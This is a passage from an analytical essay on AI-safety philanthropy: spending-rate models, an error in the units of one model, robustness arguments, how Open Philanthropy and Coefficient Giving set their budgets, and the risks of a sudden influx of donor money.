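The result follows from the premises, but the assumed growth of the funder's capacity is questionable. Even at the lowest assumed rate, 20% a year, capacity would grow more than 160-fold between 2022 and 2050. The best answer to the commenter's question is probably to doubt the growth rate and keep the rest of the model. The late peak shows what such rapid growth would imply, but it is weak evidence about what a real funder should do.

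### An error in the units

Philip Trammell found that one result of Cook and Corlouer's model was wrong. The model uses different exponents for spending before and after the fire alarm, and he noticed that the relative value of the two seemed to depend on the unit of money. With the default settings and no effect from the existing stock, research grows with x^0.3 before the alarm and x^0.05 after it, where x is annual spending. Late spending is less productive than early spending when x is above 1, as Cook and Corlouer intended, but more productive when x is below 1. The switch therefore happens at $1 million a year if spending is measured in millions, and at $1 billion a year if it is measured in billions.

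This conclusion is worse than a restatement of the model's assumptions because it did not come from anyone's beliefs. Nobody believes that money works differently when we write it in billions.

Trammell also thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable, and he advised anyone building on it to check the details very carefully. He had only skimmed the post and barely read parts of the appendix, so he may have missed other errors.

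Cook replied that this error doesn't affect the main results because they assume no spending after the alarm, and he seems to be right. Changing the unit also changes the amounts of research and influence in the main model, but users can correct for this by adjusting the steepness of the success curve and the weights on the two stocks. The model had no such adjustment for the two exponents around the alarm. Cook had not yet gone through Trammell's other points properly, so his reply covers only this one.

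### Whether agreement between models is evidence

If every model contains some false assumptions, we might trust a conclusion more when several models lead to it. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) defend this practice in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*. They distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the causes a modeller believes to be real, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. If a conclusion still holds when we replace the tractability assumptions, it probably does not depend on them.

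Their main example is Paul Krugman's model of why industry gathers in one region. To keep the mathematics simple, Krugman treated transport costs as if part of each shipment melted on the way, like an iceberg. Other economists later made the costs proportional to distance and changed how consumers value goods, and they still found that industry gathers when transport is cheap. The result evidently does not depend on Krugman's simplified transport costs.

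Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, reply that this method can help us discover ideas but cannot confirm them, because some false assumptions always remain and models in the same field are rarely independent. Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, adds that if the new assumption is true, we can rely on it directly and do not need the comparison. If it is another simplification, we have replaced one doubtful assumption with another.

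In *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni answer that every model contains some false assumptions, so requiring only true ones would rule out all modelling. Two false assumptions can still be informative if we have no reason to think they distort the result in the same way. Kuorikoski et al. agree that comparing models cannot replace data, and that it helps only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic. They also partly share the worry about models with a common framework. If a whole field relies on assumptions that nobody questions, agreement among its models does not test those assumptions.

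Agreement between two models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose we have no view on a question, and each model has an 80% chance of giving the right answer. If their errors are independent and they agree, the answer is 94% likely to be right. If the second model is effectively a copy of the first, the figure stays at 80%. If there is an even chance that it is a copy, the figure is 86%.

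Dickens's donor model and Cook and Corlouer's spending model agree that shorter timelines call for faster spending. They treat leftover money differently and use different success curves, so the agreement does not depend on those choices. But in both models a single funder controls all the money, the date of AGI follows a log-normal distribution, and spending cannot change that date. Cook and Corlouer also cite earlier work by Dickens. The agreement is therefore some evidence for the conclusion, but weaker than agreement between two independent models would be. Trammell reached different conclusions, partly by dropping the single-funder assumption.

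The models disagree on the rates. When the median date for AGI is about a decade away, Dickens gets 5% a year, while Cook and Corlouer get 25 to 35%. The models' agreement therefore supports the direction of their advice but not any particular rate.

Ecology has a better example of independent models agreeing. Models that use equations for whole populations predict that a poison that kills both predators and prey will raise the ratio of prey to predators. Simulations of individual animals, which need different simplifications, predict the same. A comparable test for timing models might be to simulate many separate funders and researchers who react to one another.

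### A test for any piece of advice

Dickens built his model because he did not trust his intuitions about how compounding investments, timelines and extinction risk interact. He concluded that people who link short timelines to fast spending were not simply misunderstanding exponential growth, unless his program contained the same mistake. Readers can check a model's advice in a similar way without rebuilding the model.

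The first test is to change something that should not matter, such as the unit of money or the length of a time step. If the advice changes, it is an artefact or an error. The second is to look for inputs that would reverse the advice. If none would, the modeller built the advice into the equations and needs to justify the equations themselves. The last is to explain the advice in one sentence without mathematics and ask whether that sentence is believable.

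The earlier formula for dividing effort between early and late AI, kp/(kp + 1 − p), gives early work 43% of the effort if early AI has a 20% chance (p) and success there is worth three times as much (k). Changing units has no effect because the formula contains only ratios. Different values of p and k change the split, but neither case gets zero as long as both are possible and worth something. The advice to hedge at all is therefore built into the formula, which assumes that the first bit of work on a neglected scenario is so valuable that every scenario should get some.

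That is believable if small amounts of work help. But suppose neither case can go well with less than 60% of the community's effort. A 43–57 split would then fail in both. The community should put all its effort into late AI, because late AI has an 80% chance of happening, while early AI's 20% chance multiplied by three is only 60%.

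## How funders set their spending rates, and what the models contributed

Philanthropists now give more than ten times as much to AI safety as they did when Dickens, and later Cook and Corlouer, advised faster spending. Funders attribute the increase mostly to shorter timelines, better projects and the prospect of new donors, and they hardly mention formal models.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its budgets

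The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. They intend to give away nearly all their fortune before they die, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason*.

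In 2015, Open Philanthropy set a budget of 5% of its available capital a year. Its co-founder Karnofsky kept the figure for another year in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (2016). The figure did not come from a model. A relatively small percentage seemed right for an organisation with a lot to learn, and 5% seemed relatively small. Giving was well below the budget, though it rose from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016.

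Karnofsky compared grants with the "last dollar", the money the funder would spend last. He imagined four ways that later opportunities might prove five times as good as the best global health charities, each with an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one would happen is 34%, so on average the last dollar would do at least 1.7 times as much good as those charities. One of the four was that a cause such as AI risk might come to need billions of dollars. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years but had seen few projects to fund, so AI was a reason to keep money for later.

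By 2022, Open Philanthropy had its own timing model, which covered global health, not AI safety. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) describes a Monte Carlo simulation with a recommended spending rate of roughly 8 to 10% of the remaining assets each year. The idea is to rank all the grants the funder could make over 50 years and pay for the best ones until the money runs out. The last grant funded sets the bar for all the others, so a funder with less money needs a higher bar.

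Open Philanthropy lost about 40% of its assets in six months because the stock market fell. Its model suggested giving $250 million to $450 million that year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. Open Philanthropy chose $350 million instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned.

FTX collapsed that November, and Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants, which fund work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explains how the funder then set a new bar for grants. Staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months and calculated how much they could spend each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, a funder can give away about 8% of its starting capital every year for 20 years, or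 5.5% for 50 years.

Karnofsky set a funding bar at which spending could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace, which implies a rate of about 4% a year. Between 40 and 70% of the money granted in the previous 18 months would have met the new bar.

He noted that planning for 20 years or 50 makes little difference to annual spending. Much shorter horizons allow higher spending. By the same calculation, a funder that wants to use up its capital in ten years can spend 13% of the starting amount each year, and one that wants to do so in five can spend 23%.

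### Annual giving to AI safety

Coefficient Giving reports its AI safety grants since 2024 in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Longterm Wiki quotes an overview from the forum LessWrong for 2023, and Cook and Corlouer give an estimate for 2021.

| Year | Grants | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $80 million | AI risk |
| 2023 | $46 million | AI safety |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
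| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | The same |

The categories differ, so giving may not really have fallen between 2021 and 2023. But the recent growth is too large for these differences to explain. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, has hardly changed its rate of spending. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of public information and best guesses, estimates that the fund gave $35 million in 2025 and reports plans for $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Tallinn is also paying into a new fund, Lightcone Commons, so his total giving may still rise.

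The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants from other people's donations, is closing and spending its remaining balance. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) says that its managers have more valuable things to do and that many of their favourite grants were legally complicated. These reasons have little to do with when AI will arrive.

### Spending as a share of capital

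Todd's 2021 figure of roughly 1% a year covers the effective altruism community's giving to all causes. Cook and Corlouer estimated the rate for AI risk alone. They divided Open Philanthropy's $80 million by a sixth of its $17.8 billion in capital, assuming that at least a sixth was for AI. That gives 2.7%, hence their "at most 3%". If only a tenth was for AI, the rate was 4.5%.

The size of the fortune is also uncertain. Published estimates of Moskovitz's wealth include $14.3 billion at the end of 2017 and $8.2 billion in October 2022. Open Philanthropy gave roughly $400 million to all causes in 2021 and over $650 million in 2022, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Dividing these sums by wealth estimates of $17.8 billion and $8.2 billion gives spending rates of 2.2% and 7.9%. Giving grew by about 60%, and the rest of the increase in the rate came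 from the fall in share prices.

The next table shows how much the current rate for AI safety depends on the assumed capital.

| Capital assumed for AI safety | Rate in 2025 | Rate in 2026, at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Half of $17.8 billion | 4% | 11% |
| A sixth of $17.8 billion | 12% | 34% |
| Half of $8.2 billion | 9% | 24% |
| A sixth of $8.2 billion | 26% | 73% |

These rates are probably overestimates, because the grants include other donors' money and some cover several years. For example, Coefficient Giving has promised the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three years.

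We can still be fairly confident that the rate has risen. Even if only half of the $1 billion is Moskovitz and Tuna's own money for a single year, and all of their wealth is now for AI safety, the rate would be above the 2.7% of 2021 unless they had more than $18.5 billion. They also give large sums to other causes, so the true threshold is higher.

### Patience or spending down

Patient philanthropy is the view that donors can often do more good by investing their money for decades than by giving it away now. Philip Trammell, who found the error in the units of Cook and Corlouer's model, developed much of the theory. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, set up the Patient Philanthropy Fund to invest donations in this way.

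In a simple version of the theory, each year's spending has logarithmic returns in that year, and the funder discounts later years only because something might make its money useless. The best share of capital to spend each year then equals the discount rate, whatever the investments earn. A higher investment return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the funder richer and so able to spend more now. With logarithmic returns to spending, these two effects cancel.

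With a 2% discount rate and a 7% return, the funder spends 2% a year and its capital grows by 5%. After 50 years it can spend about twelve times as much each year as at the start. If there is also a 10% yearly chance that AI arrives and makes the money useless, the discount rate rises to 12%, and the capital halves about every 14 years. A patient donor and one who wants to spend down their capital may therefore agree about everything except how soon money will stop being useful. The formula can't replace the spending model, though, because safety research accumulates over many years instead of producing its benefits in the year of the grant.

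In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, Tuna says that she and Moskovitz are approaching "a spend-down rate". They have given away more than $5 billion. She regrets how slowly they acted on lead poisoning, which they identified as a possible cause to fund in 2019. They delayed partly to wait for more research, while lead did irreversible harm to children.

Projects funded by early grants can also grow faster than investments. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, the research fellowship. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the fellowship's first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains several cohorts of around 100 a year. An investment would have needed an extraordinary return to match that growth. But like Ord's examples of early work, MATS was chosen in hindsight because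 it succeeded.

### Good projects as the limit on spending

In 2021, a commenter on Dickens's essay suggested that AI timelines had little to do with Open Philanthropy's savings rate. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy spent whatever it could on good projects and saved the rest. In that case, using a model to calculate that a funder should spend 3% or 12% of its money a year is of little use if the funder can find good projects for only 1%.

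Dickens accepted that the best spending rate would not matter if it was certainly above what the community could spend, but he was not that sure it was. He also thought that knowing the rate would still be useful if funders could help the field grow. Todd estimated that about half of the community's capital was too hard to sell quickly, which also limited spending.

The commenter's explanation fits the early years well. Open Philanthropy spent less than its 5% budget in 2015 and 2016, when Karnofsky saw few AI projects to support. In *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, Sempere (2022) plotted Open Philanthropy's annual giving against Moskovitz's wealth and found little correlation, which suggests that it was not spending a fixed share of its capital.

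After FTX collapsed, money was the limit. Open Philanthropy raised its bar because it had more good applications than it was willing to fund. By early 2025, according to Coefficient Giving, funding and talent were holding back technical safety work, and a shortage of useful research directions no longer was. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for such work, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In 2026, it says its main limit is staff time.

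The supply of projects also depends partly on the funder. Partly because of shorter timelines, Coefficient Giving now encourages organisations to ask for more money, looks for people to found new ones and approves grants faster. It recently approved $10 million for an AI safety institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. A funder in a hurry creates more projects, so the commenter's explanation and the timelines explanation can both be true.

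### Evidence that a timing model changed a decision

The clearest case is the 2022 simulation that Open Philanthropy used to set its bar for global health, but its effect on the final sum may have been small. Cutting the planned $500 million by 40%, in line with the fall in assets, would have given $300 million, which is also within the model's range. Berger and Favaloro say that giving $100 million more or less than the ideal amount would hardly have reduced their overall impact. Cook and Corlouer's post came out three months later, so it could not have prompted this work.

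The Patient Philanthropy Fund may be another case of models influencing a funder, because its approach matches the conclusions of the patient models. But it is evidence that models led to more saving, not to faster spending on AI safety.

Karnofsky said that formal methods had not changed what Open Philanthropy did with its longtermist grants. He thought the ideal would be to estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant. He had tried this and seen others try, but the results never convinced him enough to overrule his informal judgement. He thought a better attempt might work but would take far more time than anyone had put in. He wrote this three months after Cook and Corlouer published their model, though he did not say which attempts he had in mind.

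Coefficient Giving's largest increases came in 2025 and 2026, well after the models. Its explanation cites rapid progress in AI, the growth of AI companies' revenue and the author's use of AI, but no timing model. Tuna says she became persuaded that AI was urgent by watching the evidence accumulate and trusting the colleagues who knew most about it, rather than by any single argument.

Shared assumptions probably explain most of the agreement between the models and the funders. Modellers and grantmakers both think that money is worth less after AI arrives and that an earlier arrival is a reason to spend faster. They also belong to the same community and read the same forecasts. Some influence ran from funders to models, since Cook took several of his inputs from Open Philanthropy's grants. A model may still have persuaded some grantmaker in private, but there would be no public record of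 it.

The agreement on actual rates means very little, because the ranges are so wide that they could easily overlap by coincidence. Cook and Corlouer recommended 5 to 35% a year, depending on the inputs, and the estimates for 2026 run from 11 to 73%.

Coefficient Giving says in its letter that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, and that it needs more researchers who can bridge it. This gap may be one reason why models have had so little effect. A recommended spending rate for the whole community does not much help a grantmaker decide whether to give a particular team $2 million or $5 million.

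### FTX and the money available

Within weeks of Cook's estimate, the FTX collapse cut the starting capital for AI risk from $4 billion to about $2.3 billion. This loss lowers the score of the best schedule by roughly a quarter, based on interpolation between the budgets that Cook and Corlouer tested. It should also lower the recommended spending rate, because poorer funders in their model save more.

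By contrast, Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist giving to stay flat or rise, even though it had raised its bar for grants, because so many good projects had lost their funding. In a model with one funder, the collapse is only a loss of capital, but in reality it also removed another funder, which made Open Philanthropy's next grant more valuable.

By 2026 the trend had reversed. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will direct $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million in 2025. It forecasts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, up from nothing in 2025. The figures for all the listed funders total about $1.8 billion for 2026, up from about $550 million for 2025.

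That total is rough, because the bulletin counts some money twice and estimates Longview's figure by doubling its first-half amount. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers subjects such as AI's effect on young people, so only part of its money may reduce existential risk. But much more money could follow, because employees of AI companies are about to become very rich as those companies sell shares to the public.

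### Spending before the new money arrives

The case for spending before companies and governments crowd the field also applies to new donors. Suppose total giving rises from $550 million to $1.8 billion in a year, and research depends on spending as it does in Cook and Corlouer's model. An extra dollar then buys about 44% as much research in the second year as in the first. Even if the funder's investments grow by 20%, saving the dollar for that year cuts the research it buys by almost half.

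Coefficient Giving makes the more practical argument that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If they grow now, they can also make better use of the new donations when these arrive. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The fund that replaces the Long-Term Future Fund has a similar purpose on a much smaller scale. Lundin's *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) describes it as a bet that a lot of money is coming and that the field has too few organisations to use it.

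Funders disagree about what they need to spend this money well. Coefficient Giving wants more grantmakers. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, doubts that a shortage of evaluation time is the main bottleneck, and thinks the field needs to get better at noticing important ideas that others have missed. If the manager is right, hiring more staff will speed up grants without making them much better.

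### How a flood of money could do harm

In *The Flood*, the political commentator Leicht warns that money from AI company employees could damage the politics of AI safety. Only a handful of groups in Washington campaign on the subject, and most use similar tactics. If all the new money goes through them, opponents will have an easy target and can raise money to fight it. Politicians who care about safety but dislike those groups' other positions may stay away from the issue.

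Leicht points to a 2026 congressional primary in New York, where one political group spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety, and a rival group did the same to stop him. Bores lost despite about $19 million in support, and Leicht says fights like this have made other candidates reluctant to discuss AI at all.

Leicht wants donors to build many separate organisations first, with different political allies and different ideas about policy. Such groups need time to acquire experienced staff, a reputation and tested messages. He therefore advises future donors to announce their interests before they have the money, and established funders to start new groups now. He agrees with Coefficient Giving on this point, but is much more worried about the money arriving before the organisations are ready.

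He also considers the opposite view, that a single well-funded campaign with one strategy has the best chance of passing a law. He replies that once a group has persuaded some politicians to care about AI safety, giving it more money achieves little. One primary is weak evidence for that claim. His argument is also about political spending, so it does not show that research grants would cause a similar backlash.

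If he is right, Cook and Corlouer's model needs to treat influence differently, because it assumes that spending can be wasteful but never harmful. If some political spending strengthens the opposition, funders should hold back part of the influence budget until there are enough organisations to use it, even when AI is close.
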